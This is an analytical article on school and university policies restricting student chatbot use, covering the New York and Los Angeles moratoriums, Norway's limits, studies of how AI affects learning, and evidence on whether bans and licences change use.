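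Enforcement is the weakest part of New York's policy. Officials described no clear way to make schools comply, and Mamdani said the city would trust teachers, principals and superintendents. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, worried that educators would have to "figure out after the fact" whether their software was allowed. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) calls it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to switch off generative AI across a whole district. Both cities have seen plenty of evidence of this in the lists of barred products and the dispute over Google Search that followed.

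### Who else has restricted chatbots

Norway acted before either city, announcing in June 2026 a near ban on AI tools for pupils in grades one to seven, aged about 6 to 13, from late August (Jungco, 2026, *Norway Sets Strict AI Limits for Elementary Schools*). Pulse Nigeria's *Norway bans AI tools for children under 13 in schools* reports that pupils aged 14 to 16 may use AI only under a teacher's supervision, while schools will encourage students of 17 and over to use it responsibly.

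Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, reported in September that about half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election had signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. Sequeira adds that smaller districts in five states, including Texas and Minnesota, have restricted or banned chatbots, though some allow approved products under supervision. These policies are better described as restrictions than moratoriums. The US Department of Education told schools in August that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision, so other districts have little reason to expect federal resistance.

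Campaigners want longer pauses. The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of New York parents, teachers and students, had asked for a two-year pause. More than 250 experts and organisations signed a statement in April 2026 calling for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI in schools, according to Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*. Fairplay, the children's advocacy group leading that campaign, argues in *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026) that other districts have no reason not to copy Los Angeles.

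In *A summer of AI bans in schools*, Merod (2026) traces both cities' moratoriums to local groups of parents, teachers and community members. Merod also reports that some education technology experts fear the effect on other districts. Lila Byock, founder of the Los Angeles group Schools Beyond Screens, told K-12 Dive that the moratoriums prove "the people have the power to reclaim US public schools from corporate influence".

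### Whether chatbots displace the effort of learning

The case for a pause on student chatbot use has four premises: chatbots can displace the effort that produces learning, children are more exposed to harm than adults, the benefits are unproven, and schools would find it hard to withdraw chatbots later. Someone could accept the first two and still prefer careful rules to a pause. The last two favor a pause because schools seem to lose little by waiting if the benefits are unproven, and putting off a pause seems dangerous if chatbots are hard to withdraw.

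When announcing New York's policy, Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Many teachers have similar concerns. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), 55% of teachers said that students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54% said that it makes critical thinking skills harder to build.

A poll of teachers can't measure what pupils have learned. SmarterArticles objects that three recent papers cited in support of the moratoriums studied undergraduates rather than children, and that one consisted of 13 interviews. But researchers have run experiments in secondary schools.

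The best-known study is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took a test without any help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks, some could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and others used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers.

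During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On the test, though, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, who had never had a chatbot. Students who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can interfere with learning. It is also the best argument against a general pause, because the harm came from a chatbot that gave away answers, and a redesigned version largely avoided it. Supporters of a pause can reply that the redesigned chatbot more than doubled practice scores but produced no clear gain on the test. A school that judged it by practice scores would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

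In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (2026), Kreijkes and colleagues had about 400 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England each study two passages, using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both. Three days later, pupils understood and remembered a passage better if they had taken notes on it, with or without the chatbot, than if they had used the chatbot alone. Most of them still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, which is a good reason for schools not to decide on a moratorium by pupils' preferences alone.

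In a third experiment, summarised in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), Contractor and Reyes tested how long the gains from AI last. Access to AI raised test scores. A week later, the gains persisted for students who had used AI for augmentation, in which it works with the student, but faded for those who had used it for automation, in which it does the work. The two economists describe the wider evidence on learning as mixed, citing 15 studies that include *Does AI help or hurt learning?* (2026) by Franco, Irmert and Isaksson.

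Less effort doesn't always mean less learning. In *Coach not crutch* (2026), Lira and colleagues found that adults who practised writing with AI improved more than those who practised without it, even though they put in less effort. They may have learned from the examples the AI gave them.

The argument about effort is therefore convincing for chatbots that hand over answers, but much less convincing when applied to all AI tutors. The school experiments described here also tested pupils of about 14 and over, most of whom New York's moratorium does not cover. The city has to extrapolate from those results to younger children, such as a seven-year-old learning to read. This is a judgment, but it seems reasonable because younger children have more basic skills still to learn and are probably worse at noticing when they haven't learned something.

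### The loss of supervised practice

If whether students learn depends on how they use a chatbot, someone has to teach them to use it well. Ross (2026) argues in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that this teaching may ultimately matter more than restriction, because students need to know when to use AI and which thinking to do themselves.

The objection is strongest against Los Angeles. Its previous policy already kept chatbots from younger children and required older ones to take a lesson first. By blocking approved tools, the district ended the use that teachers could most easily monitor, but did not affect teenagers' chatbot use on their phones. New York's high school students will get 90 minutes of AI lessons a year, but most of them won't take part in a pilot. Norway's staged approach addresses the objection better, since pupils practise under a teacher before they are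 expected to use AI responsibly by themselves.

Some supporters of a pause reject AI lessons altogether. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls AI literacy "a Trojan Horse" for privatisation and standardisation. The union has reason to be suspicious of lessons written by technology companies. But without buying any product, a teacher could spend an hour on how chatbots can invent references or flatter users, and pupils who use AI at home would benefit.

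### Children's exposure to harm

The Massachusetts union also worries about children's attention, relationships and emotional development, and objects to companies collecting their data. Nicki Petrossi of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition told Axios that one parent calls today's children "the guinea pig generation". Another parent complained that a five-year-old "who still believes in the Tooth Fairy" was being asked to interact with chatbots.

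Children are plausibly more exposed, because a young child may not understand that a friendly program has no feelings or that it can be wrong. The risk varies greatly by product, though. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely child to confide in it is much more worrying than a program that gives hints about fractions. New York bars both kinds of program through eighth grade.

Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the moratorium coalition, thinks the policy should cover high schools too, because teenagers are "extremely vulnerable" and some people use chatbots as free therapy. Loosening the policy at 14 is harder to justify if the main danger is emotional dependence, since 15-year-olds may need at least as much protection as ten-year-olds. Concentrating on younger children makes more sense if the main danger is failing to learn basic skills.

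The most serious objection to a moratorium is that pupils can still use chatbots at home, since a school's block doesn't reach their own phones. Chalkbeat reports that New York's policy offers no new specifics on AI use outside school, although the lack of them was a major criticism of the March draft. Samuels said schools would need to enlist parents.

A school can reasonably refuse to expose children to a risk even if it can't remove that risk from their homes. It is also responsible for what it tells them to use, and a parent who keeps a five-year-old away from chatbots can fairly complain if the teacher assigns one. The objection that pupils can still use chatbots at home is stronger for older pupils, because parents control most of what a five-year-old does online but rather little of what a 16-year-old does. A school block therefore protects the younger child much more completely.

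### Whether the benefits are unproven

State Senator Andrew Gounardes welcomed New York's moratorium and accused technology companies of offering "big promises of benefits but little evidence to back them up". It makes sense to ask for that evidence before pupils use chatbots, because they go through second grade only once.

Some evidence suggests that chatbot use can benefit students. *From chalkboards to chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria in which secondary students used a GPT-4 chatbot in after-school English sessions with teachers' guidance. After six weeks, their English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of students outside the program, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But the comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time and teaching.

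Supporters of a pause differ over how much proof they want. The Massachusetts Teachers Association wants people to understand the risks fully first, a standard that no textbook or teaching method could meet. The Parabola Center's more practical model policy would have districts require independent evidence of safety, privacy and effectiveness before they approve a product for students.

A new product can't meet even that standard without a trial. New York's pilots could provide one, but they are only in high schools, so they can't show whether a reading tutor helps six-year-olds. That is one of the questions the city will face when the moratorium ends.

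Critics add that some pupils are already benefiting. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs or learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out". New York's exceptions address much of this concern. Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, wrongly called the city's policy a blanket ban "without exceptions". He also argued, more fairly, that teachers were already using these tools to give pupils faster feedback on classroom work.

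### Whether schools could withdraw chatbots later

The Parabola Center argues that schools will struggle to remove generative AI once it is part of students' and teachers' daily lives. New York and Los Angeles both had trouble removing AI from products they already used.

Yet the same two districts are also the best counterexample, because they managed to withdraw, even though the withdrawal was untidy and incomplete. According to SmarterArticles, they spent about three years moving towards chatbots and then reversed course in one summer.

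Restrictions can be hard to undo too. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either city loosens its rules, on a scale that the 2023 reversals did not face. A district that pauses to keep its options open may find a year later that parents regard the pause as permanent. This weakens the claim that a moratorium is easy to reverse, though it isn't a reason to avoid one.

### Unequal access

Blocking chatbots on school devices matters most to pupils who have no other device, while a classmate with a laptop and a paid subscription at home loses very little. Contractor and Reyes raise a related concern that college students who obey a ban may fall behind those who secretly ignore it, and that a ban could do the most harm to students who would learn the most from AI.

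How unfair the block is depends on whether chatbots help pupils learn. A pupil without a subscription may do better than one who uses it to avoid writing essays, as the textbook group did in Turkey. But if the subscription provides explanations that other families would have to buy from a tutor, the block widens a real gap. Both probably happen, sometimes with the same pupil.

A seventh-grader who has recently arrived from Honduras might want help with a science passage in English. In New York, the pupil could use Hello App to talk to the teacher, and the school might decide that a translation tool is also necessary. In Los Angeles, the pupil could not use a chatbot on a district laptop to explain the passage. A bilingual teacher or a translated text would be at least as good, but a school that has neither should provide an approved translation tool, an exception that would weaken the moratorium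 only slightly.

### What a one-year pause can find out

Mamdani promised to spend the year "studying the impacts of this technology". New York's Technology in Schools Coalition, which includes students, parents, teachers and union representatives, will assess the moratorium and the pilots. Its report is due in April 2027.

The city is poorly prepared to measure any change. Officials admitted to Chalkbeat that they had little data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release a survey about it. Without a baseline, the coalition can't easily tell how much the moratorium reduced AI use. The moratorium also applies to all the younger grades at once, so the city has no comparison group of similar pupils who still use AI. If reading scores rise, the new limits on screen time could be the cause instead of the moratorium.

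The city would have learned more from a phased moratorium. Amira, an AI reading tutor, was in use at 222 schools. The city could have switched off Amira's AI features in a random half of them and compared the pupils' reading in spring. Some parents would have objected to leaving the AI on in the other half, but those schools were already using it, and the result would have helped the city decide what to do at all 222.

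The coalition could still collect useful evidence by testing samples of pupils without AI, asking them confidentially about use at home, and recording what teachers used in place of the disabled software. It would also help to agree in advance which findings would justify ending the moratorium. New York's announcement doesn't include any, and without them the 2027 decision may depend mainly on which side has organised more parents.

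## Whether policies change how much chatbots are used

A ban reduces how much AI students say they would use, and almost eliminates it if someone is watching. There is much less evidence on whether an ordinary policy changes what students do at home, and hardly any on whether a campus licence leads more of them to use AI. Teachers use AI more in schools that have a policy, but the policy may not be the reason.

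Chatbot use can grow without a college-wide policy. Middlebury College in Vermont leaves AI rules to departments and instructors, and the share of its students using AI rose from 9.4% before spring 2023 to 82.7% in autumn 2024, according to Contractor and Reyes. At a college that writes a policy now, most students probably already use AI, so the policy can mainly change how often they use it and for what.

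### How a policy could change use

A policy can change access to chatbots, for example when a university buys a licence or a school blocks a website. The effect depends on what people can already get. Among AI users at Middlebury, 88.1% used the free version of ChatGPT and only 11.4% paid for any AI service. A licence there would have given many students a better chatbot, but few had no chatbot at all.

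The threat of a penalty can deter students even if the policy doesn't change their opinion of AI. How well this works presumably depends on the chance of getting caught, which is low for unsupervised work.

Learning the rules can increase or reduce chatbot use. A student who assumed that AI was forbidden may start using it after learning that it is allowed, and another may use it less after learning that their usual practice breaks the rules. Ray Yanek, an English teacher in Streator, Illinois, told Education Week (2026) that some teachers don't experiment with AI because they don't know what is acceptable. Even a fairly strict policy could lead these teachers to use AI more if it clearly allowed some uses.

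Social norms affect chatbot use because students watch each other. In a Dartmouth College survey that Contractor and Reyes cite, 39.9% of undergraduates felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many of their peers did. A ban could relieve that pressure, but only if students believed that others were obeying it.

Training may lead people to use AI more because they get better results, or less because they learn how often it is wrong. Training may also change what they ask for without changing how often they ask.

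These effects can work against each other within one university, where a licence makes a chatbot easier to get but strict course rules make students nervous about using it. In *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues, 2026), one computing instructor said students were "scared to use ChatGPT in front of me" because other courses banned it. The instructor had to keep explaining that using it wasn't cheating in their course.

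### How researchers measure use

Most figures on adoption are self-reported, and they depend heavily on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. At Middlebury, 82.7% of students used AI at least a few times a semester, about 59% at least a few times a month, 37% at least a few times a week and 11% daily or almost daily. All of these are reasonable measures of adoption, so two accurate surveys can differ by 70 points.

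Students may also hide uses they think are improper. At Dartmouth, 17.0% of students said they frequently used AI to draft essays, but students believed that 63.4% of their peers did. Some students probably underreported their own use, and some probably exaggerated their peers' use. The two figures were much closer, at 66.4% and 72.3%, for explaining difficult concepts, which is a more respectable use.

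A ban gives students a new reason to lie about using AI, which is a serious problem for studies of bans that rely on self-reported use. If reported use falls from 60% to 40% after a university forbids AI, part of the fall may come from students who still use it but no longer admit it. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Usage logs don't depend on students' memory or honesty, but they cover only one tool. A university that monitors its own chatbot has no record of what students do on personal ChatGPT accounts. An instructor in Lau and colleagues' study built a chatbot for a course but found that students preferred commercial ones, so low use in its logs would have been a poor measure of how much AI the class used. Another instructor had hundreds of logs but no time to read them.

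School logs can also make a block look more effective than it is. If pupils move from school laptops to their phones, the logs will show a large fall in use even though the pupils are asking as many questions as before.

Counting activated licences is even easier, but it is probably the least informative measure. Suppose 10,000 students activate accounts on a new campus chatbot, and 8,000 of them had already been using free ChatGPT. At most 2,000 are new AI users, and some of those may have logged in only once, out of curiosity. The other 8,000 may benefit from better privacy terms.

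Researchers can also look for signs of AI in how students work. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths learning program, covering 3.2 million interactions. They note that surveys had shown little change in how students learn, while small studies of behaviour had found widespread AI use. With records on this scale, researchers can detect changes that students don't report, such as finishing problems faster. But they can't prove that a particular student was using a chatbot, and a policy might change working times for reasons unrelated to chatbot use.

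### Middlebury students under four policies

Contractor and Reyes emailed a survey to all of Middlebury's 2,760 students between December 2024 and February 2025, and revised their paper in December 2026. Of the 739 students who began the survey, 105 stopped before the questions on AI use, leaving 634 to analyse. They weighted the answers so that each major counted in proportion to its real size.

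About a quarter of the college responded, and students interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. A separate survey by the student newspaper, with 1,026 respondents, found a similar rate of AI use (85.2%). This makes the overall rate more credible, but not students' answers on policy.

The survey asked students how likely they would be to use AI in a class under each of four policies:

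| Policy in the class | Students likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

The difference between free use and a ban is 39 points. Under a ban, 72.9% said they would be unlikely or extremely unlikely to use AI, and about 14% were neutral.

The two middle rows are more surprising, because having no policy discourages about as much intended use as allowing AI but requiring citation. Some students evidently treat the lack of a policy as a warning. An instructor who doesn't mention AI because they don't mind it may be discouraging more cautious students from using it.

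The citation requirement may discourage students from using AI partly because they don't know how to meet it. Only 31.4% said they knew how to cite AI properly. If so, a one-line example in the assignment brief would remove some of the deterrent. But other students may not want their instructor to know they used AI, and an example wouldn't change that.

#### Why these are only intentions

The researchers rightly call this comparison suggestive. Every student rated all four policies in the same question, so they could see which was strictest and adjust their answers to match. Students who saw only the ban might have answered differently. The students in the study were also predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary class, without the pressure of a real deadline.

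The percentages are a poor forecast of how many students would use AI. Just over half said they would be likely to use it in a class with no restrictions, yet more than four in five had used it during the semester. Both can be true because a student can use AI twice in a semester and still think they are unlikely to use it in any one class. The differences between policies are more useful than the percentages themselves, but they may be too large if students were reluctant to say they would break a rule.

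Responses also varied by group. Men were substantially more likely than women to say they would use AI despite a ban. Black students reported a larger drop under a ban than white students did. Arts and literature majors reported a smaller drop, perhaps because fewer of them would have used AI without a ban.

Literature students had the lowest rate of actual use, at 53.8%, compared with 87.4% in the natural sciences. Humanities instructors tend to have the strictest rules, so a simple comparison of courses would overstate the effect of bans, because part of the difference comes from literature students having less interest in AI or less use for it.

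#### What students didn't know

Among Middlebury students, 79.3% said they understood when and where they could use AI in their classes, and 19.0% found the policies unclear. The first figure may overstate how many actually did understand, since several Brandeis students were confident but wrong about their university's default ban.

The college gave every student free access to Microsoft Copilot, but only 10.0% knew about it, and only 7.6% of AI users used Copilot at all. A college therefore shouldn't count everyone it has bought access for as a user. These figures don't show what a well-advertised licence would do, because free access can't have much effect on adoption when so few students know about it.

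### A randomised ban in Norway

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at NHH Norwegian School of Economics, a leading business school, between November 2023 and April 2024. They showed each student only one policy, which avoided the main weakness of the Middlebury question.

The students imagined taking an eight-week course on environmental policy in which the professor explicitly either allowed or forbade ChatGPT during coursework. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, separately among men and women, then asked how likely the students were to use ChatGPT throughout the course.

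| | Likely to use ChatGPT if allowed | Likely to use it if forbidden | Fall in percentage points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 20.7 |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 37.2 |

Because participants saw a randomly chosen version, the ban itself caused these falls in intended use. The difference between men and women was small enough to be due to chance when the professor allowed ChatGPT, but it grew to 21 points under the ban.

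Men and women still responded differently to the ban after the researchers accounted for their attitudes to AI, such as how useful they found it or whether they thought using it was cheating. Carvajal and colleagues suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules or trust the professor's judgment, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

Women with the highest admission grades reacted most strongly. This finding is less certain than the main one, since only 55% of the students gave a valid grade. If it is right, a ban mostly changes the behaviour of conscientious students, who were perhaps the least likely to misuse a chatbot.

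#### Comparing Norway with Middlebury

Both studies found that a ban reduces intended use and that men are more willing than women to ignore it. In the Norwegian study, two-thirds of men and nearly half of women still expected to use ChatGPT under a ban, compared with 13.3% of all students at Middlebury.

There are several possible explanations. The Norwegian students were unusually heavy users by national standards, and a ban "during coursework" may have seemed hard to enforce when the final exam determined the grade. Middlebury students saw the ban next to three milder policies, which may have made it look more serious. Their college had also helped fund the survey, so they may have been reluctant to say they would break its rules.

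Carvajal and colleagues' design gives better evidence that a ban has an effect, but neither study shows how large the effect would be in a real course. The Norwegian students spent only about half a minute on the question. Randomly assigning real policies to whole institutions would be more convincing, but the researchers suspected that such a study would need many institutions and that few would agree to take part.

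The study's one piece of evidence from a real policy comes from NHH, which published clear AI guidelines in December 2023, partway through the survey. Men reported more AI use than women before the guidelines, and afterwards there was no gap. This fits the experiment, but it is only a correlation. Most of the students answered in November, and those who answered later may have differed from them and had had a few more months to try ChatGPT.

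### Bans in a supervised room and a real course

The clearest evidence that a ban can change actual behaviour comes from another study by Contractor and Reyes, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). The researchers brought 211 undergraduates together for two sessions about a week apart and randomly allowed or forbade AI use. They checked compliance by watching the students, reading their ChatGPT logs and asking them.

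About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so in the first session, and the other 30% chose not to. Almost none of the students who weren't allowed to use it did. The supervised ban therefore cut use by roughly 70 percentage points, far more than one would expect from either survey.

This supports supervising any assessment in which AI use would invalidate the result. It is weak evidence about take-home essays, where students are unsupervised and have days to work.

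*Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with the same instructor, assignments and exams. One section, with 29 students, could use AI if they disclosed it, and spent half of the first lecture learning how to use it. The other, with 28 students, could not use AI as a substitute for their own work, and spent the same amount of time on traditional study methods.

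The researchers then asked about AI use in the students' other courses, where the rules didn't depend on the section. Halfway through the semester, about a third of the students in the no-AI section said they never used AI in those courses, compared with about a tenth in the AI section. By the end, the two sections used it there about equally often.

One course's ban therefore seems to have had little lasting effect on how often students used AI in the rest of their degree. Students in the AI section did report longer sessions, with about half typically spending 15 to 30 minutes with AI on an assignment, compared with a quarter of students in the other section.

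These results are tentative because the instructor chose each section's policy, and half the no-AI students had transferred from another institution, compared with a quarter of the AI students. With fewer than 30 students in each section, a few unusual answers could produce or hide a difference. The AI section received both permission and training, so the study can't separate their effects.

Most importantly, the comparison doesn't show how many students broke the ban. The researchers thought that students in both sections probably used AI on homework, whatever the policy. Instructors in Lau and colleagues' study had similar suspicions. One had forbidden AI and tried to ignore it for as long as possible, then concluded that students were using it for assignments and doing badly on supervised tests. The marks make that plausible, but the instructor couldn't see what the students had done at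 home.

### Training and the kind of use

Many universities tell students to use AI "for learning, not solutions". *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of ways to teach this in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. The researchers assigned all 1,024 enrolled students to one of four kinds of instruction and analysed the 431 who completed every stage.

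The first group read a two-sentence reminder to treat AI as a tutor and not a shortcut, much like the advice in many university policies. The second read comic strips in which a student asked for help well. The third built good prompts by choosing each part from a list of options. The fourth did the same, but also wrote the parts in their own words and got automated feedback.

The researchers scored the students' prompts on six criteria, including whether students explained what they were stuck on and told the chatbot not to give the answer. Scores rose by 8 percentage points in the group with the reminder and by 51 points in the group that practised writing prompts. The gains remained six weeks later, when students took another test on paper during the final exam.

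Since the assignment was random, the extra practice caused the extra improvement. The 8-point gain is harder to interpret because every group received some instruction, and students might have improved a little over the term without any reminder. Either way, a university that relies on two sentences in a policy should expect a small effect.

The trial provides weaker evidence about how much students used AI. Students in all four groups reported that they kept using chatbots for learning, but there was no untrained group for comparison. Students who write good prompts in a test may also not do so when an assignment is due soon. The groups did equally well on the final exam, so better prompts had not yet led to better results.

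This kind of training could still be worthwhile if it leads students to ask for explanations instead of answers. Counting logins or minutes would not show that change, so a university might wrongly conclude that its policy had failed.

### Teachers in schools with a policy

Gallup surveyed more than 2,000 American teachers in April 2025 for the Walton Family Foundation (*Teaching for Tomorrow*, 2025). In schools with an AI policy, 70% of teachers had used AI for work that school year, compared with 60% in schools without one. Only 19% of teachers said their school had a policy.

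The survey found that school policies and AI use tend to occur together. The Walton Family Foundation announced this finding under the heading "School Policies Drive Adoption", but the survey doesn't show that policies increase use. The same pattern would appear if heavy use led schools to write policies, or if something else led to both.

Teachers in schools with a policy also estimated that they saved more time, an average of 2.3 hours a week compared with 1.7 in schools without one. That is 35% more, though the foundation reports 26%, apparently because it divided the difference by the larger number. If the averages include teachers who never use AI, part of the difference is due to schools with a policy having more users.

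#### How a useless policy could look effective

Imagine 100 schools of equal size, in which policies have no effect whatever. In 35 of them, a keen principal or a good technology budget means that 75% of teachers use AI. In the other 65, only 55% do. The keen schools are also quicker to write a policy:

| | Keen schools (75% use AI) | Other schools (55% use AI) | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a policy | 15 | 5 | 70% |
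| Without a policy | 20 | 60 | 60% |

This example produces exactly the gap that Gallup found. It shows that the gap could arise even if school policies were useless, though it doesn't prove that they are.

Some evidence suggests that schools with policies differ in other ways. Gallup found that 65% of suburban teachers used AI, compared with 58% in cities and 57% in towns and rural areas. A later survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 found that those in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely to receive guidance, most of it informal (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Teachers who use AI may also be more likely to know that their school has a policy, because they have had a reason to look for one.

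The bias could be in the opposite direction for restrictive policies. A school that discovers a lot of cheating may respond by banning chatbots, and a survey would then show strict rules and heavy student use at the same school. Someone could misread this as evidence that bans increase chatbot use.

#### What the guidance recommends

A policy's effect should also depend on the guidance it gives teachers. In the 2026 survey, only 18% of teachers had received formal guidance on using AI in their work. 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had received none.

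Formal guidance was more often favourable to AI than informal guidance. Of the teachers with formal guidance on making student materials, 69% said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. Few teachers received guidance that discouraged AI for any task. The share was highest for grading, at 10%.

Gallup's 2025 comparison may therefore mostly reflect policies that welcome AI, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict what happens when a district adopts a strict one. Malek Ash and Senseman's report of the 2026 results doesn't include a new comparison of use with and without a policy, so the ten-point gap from 2025 is still the latest figure.

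### University staff and technology acceptance

Lau and colleagues surveyed 169 computing instructors, mainly through email lists and forums, and interviewed another 13 who had already changed their courses. Only 26% of survey respondents said that institutional constraints or policies had a positive effect on their ability to integrate AI. The other 74% did not necessarily find policies harmful, because they could also give a neutral answer.

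The instructors wanted to use AI more than they did. While 80% thought it important to include AI in the computing curriculum, only 37% often used it in course activities. Almost all the interviewees said that neither their department nor their university gave them specific guidance on using AI in teaching, which means many of them had no detailed policy that could have helped. They also lacked time, staff and money for paid tools, which a better-worded policy would not provide.

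People who answer a survey sent to an email list about AI tend to have strong opinions on AI, and computing instructors are not typical of university staff. The researchers present their percentages as describing these respondents, not as estimates for the profession.

Other researchers use technology-acceptance models, which are meant to explain why people take up a new tool. The best-known versions focus on whether people think the tool is useful and easy to use. Some researchers add institutional support to these models to test whether a university's guidance and resources can change staff members' attitudes or skills.

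*Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (Yang, Öge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 148 academics and 124 professional services staff at one Russell Group university. Respondents rated how clear the university's guidance was and whether it provided enough support, then chose the three main barriers to using AI in their work.

Neither guidance nor support significantly predicted how positive people felt about AI or how much they knew about it. This is some evidence against the idea that clearer guidance will win over reluctant staff. But the statistical model fitted the data only moderately well, the participants were volunteers, and the researchers analysed the barriers they reported, not how much they used AI.

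The barriers differed by job. Academics outside science and technology worried most about ethics, especially cheating and the loss of critical thinking. Professional services staff more often named institutional problems such as licences and unclear rules. A university could fix these institutional problems fairly quickly, but buying a better chatbot won't change the mind of a literature lecturer who thinks chatbots damage students' writing.

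People with a more positive view of AI also reported more institutional barriers. This makes sense, because people are more likely to be frustrated by restrictions on a tool they want to use. Complaints about a university's policy therefore don't necessarily mean that adoption is low, since they may come from the keenest chatbot users.

The written comments support this. The largest group, 21 comments, came from staff who opposed using AI in their teaching at all. Another 20 came from staff who objected that the university authorised only Copilot, which some considered worse than ChatGPT or Claude. Nine came from staff who found the policy unclear, some of whom avoided AI for that reason. Clearer guidance could plausibly increase use in this last group, though perhaps not across the whole university.

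### Following use over time

A researcher who can't assign policies at random might compare chatbot use before and after a new rule, but other things change over the same period. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) examines courses before and after ChatGPT's release, and notes that the technology, students' use of it and instructors' policies have all changed since then. If a course relaxes its rules in the same year that chatbots get much better, more students would probably have used them even under the old rules.

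A comparison group helps show whether a policy changed chatbot use. Suppose use rises from 50% to 60% in courses that introduce a ban, and from 50% to 75% in similar courses that don't. The comparison suggests that the ban reduced use by 15 percentage points, whereas the before-and-after change in the courses with the ban would suggest that it increased use by 10. The estimated reduction assumes that use would have grown equally in both groups without the ban, which is doubtful if instructors introduce bans because they expect trouble.

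The same difficulty applies to national trends. Gallup's *Voices of Gen Z* (2025) found that students whose schools had clear AI policies were more likely to use AI regularly. Over the next year, the share of school pupils who said their school had a policy rose by 23 points, MeriTalk reports, but weekly use among Generation Z as a whole rose by only four points, according to K-12 Dive. An Education Week (2026) interview about the newer survey also contrasted schools' growing interest in AI with young people's flat use.

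The survey figures are too coarse to rule out an effect from the new policies. If a policy raised a pupil's chance of using AI each week by ten percentage points, and another 23% of pupils came under one, overall use would rise by only 2.3 points, which would be hard to detect within a change of four points. The survey also covers young adults, many of whom have left school. Lower use at schools that banned AI could also have offset higher use at schools that encouraged it.

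#### Campus licences

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of campus licences. Universities spend millions on them, partly to widen access, but no good study seems to have compared students' AI use before and after one. The number of activated accounts can't show whether a licence increased use, because it doesn't show what students used before. Middlebury's experience with Copilot suggests that a licence can have almost no effect if students don't know about it, but the college made little use of its own offer.

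California State University could have tested whether ChatGPT Edu increased chatbot use by giving it to a random half of its 23 campuses six months before the rest. A confidential survey at all 23 could have asked about every AI tool, including personal accounts. If total use had grown faster at the first campuses, the licence would probably have been the cause. If students had only switched from free accounts to the university's, the licence would still have given poorer students a better tool, but the university could not fairly claim to have increased adoption.

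Delaying the licence for half the students would have been unpopular, and some would have called it unfair. But many universities introduce new software in stages anyway, and choosing the order by lottery would cost very little.

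## Where practice departs from written policy

Suppose a course rule lets students plan an essay with a chatbot but not write with one, and a student submits two paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote. The student may never have seen the rule, may have thought that "planning" included rough paragraphs, or may have understood the rule and taken the risk. In another course, the instructor may not have written a rule at all. There are four gaps here:

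- No policy exists.
- A policy exists, but people don't know about it.
- People know the policy but can't work out how it applies to them.
- People understand the policy and ignore it.

A reminder email may help a student who hasn't seen the rule, but it won't do much to stop one who has decided to break it. A university could find out which gap it has by asking students confidentially whether a course has a rule, what the rule is, whether it allows a few described uses of a chatbot, and whether they have used one in those ways. The large surveys mostly cover only one or two of these questions, so their results are often consistent with more than one gap.

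### Schools without a policy

RAND, an American research organisation, has surveyed both AI use in schools and the rules on it. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) describes its latest student survey, which covered more than 1,000 students aged 12 to 29 in December 2025. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December, according to eSchool News (2026). CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* adds that 60% had used a chatbot for school.

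eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* summarizes an earlier RAND report by Christopher Doss and colleagues. By 2025, 54% of students and 53% of teachers of core subjects used AI for schoolwork or teaching, but only 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy on AI, and 34% of teachers reported a policy on academic integrity and AI. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, found that only 18% of principals reported any guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year.

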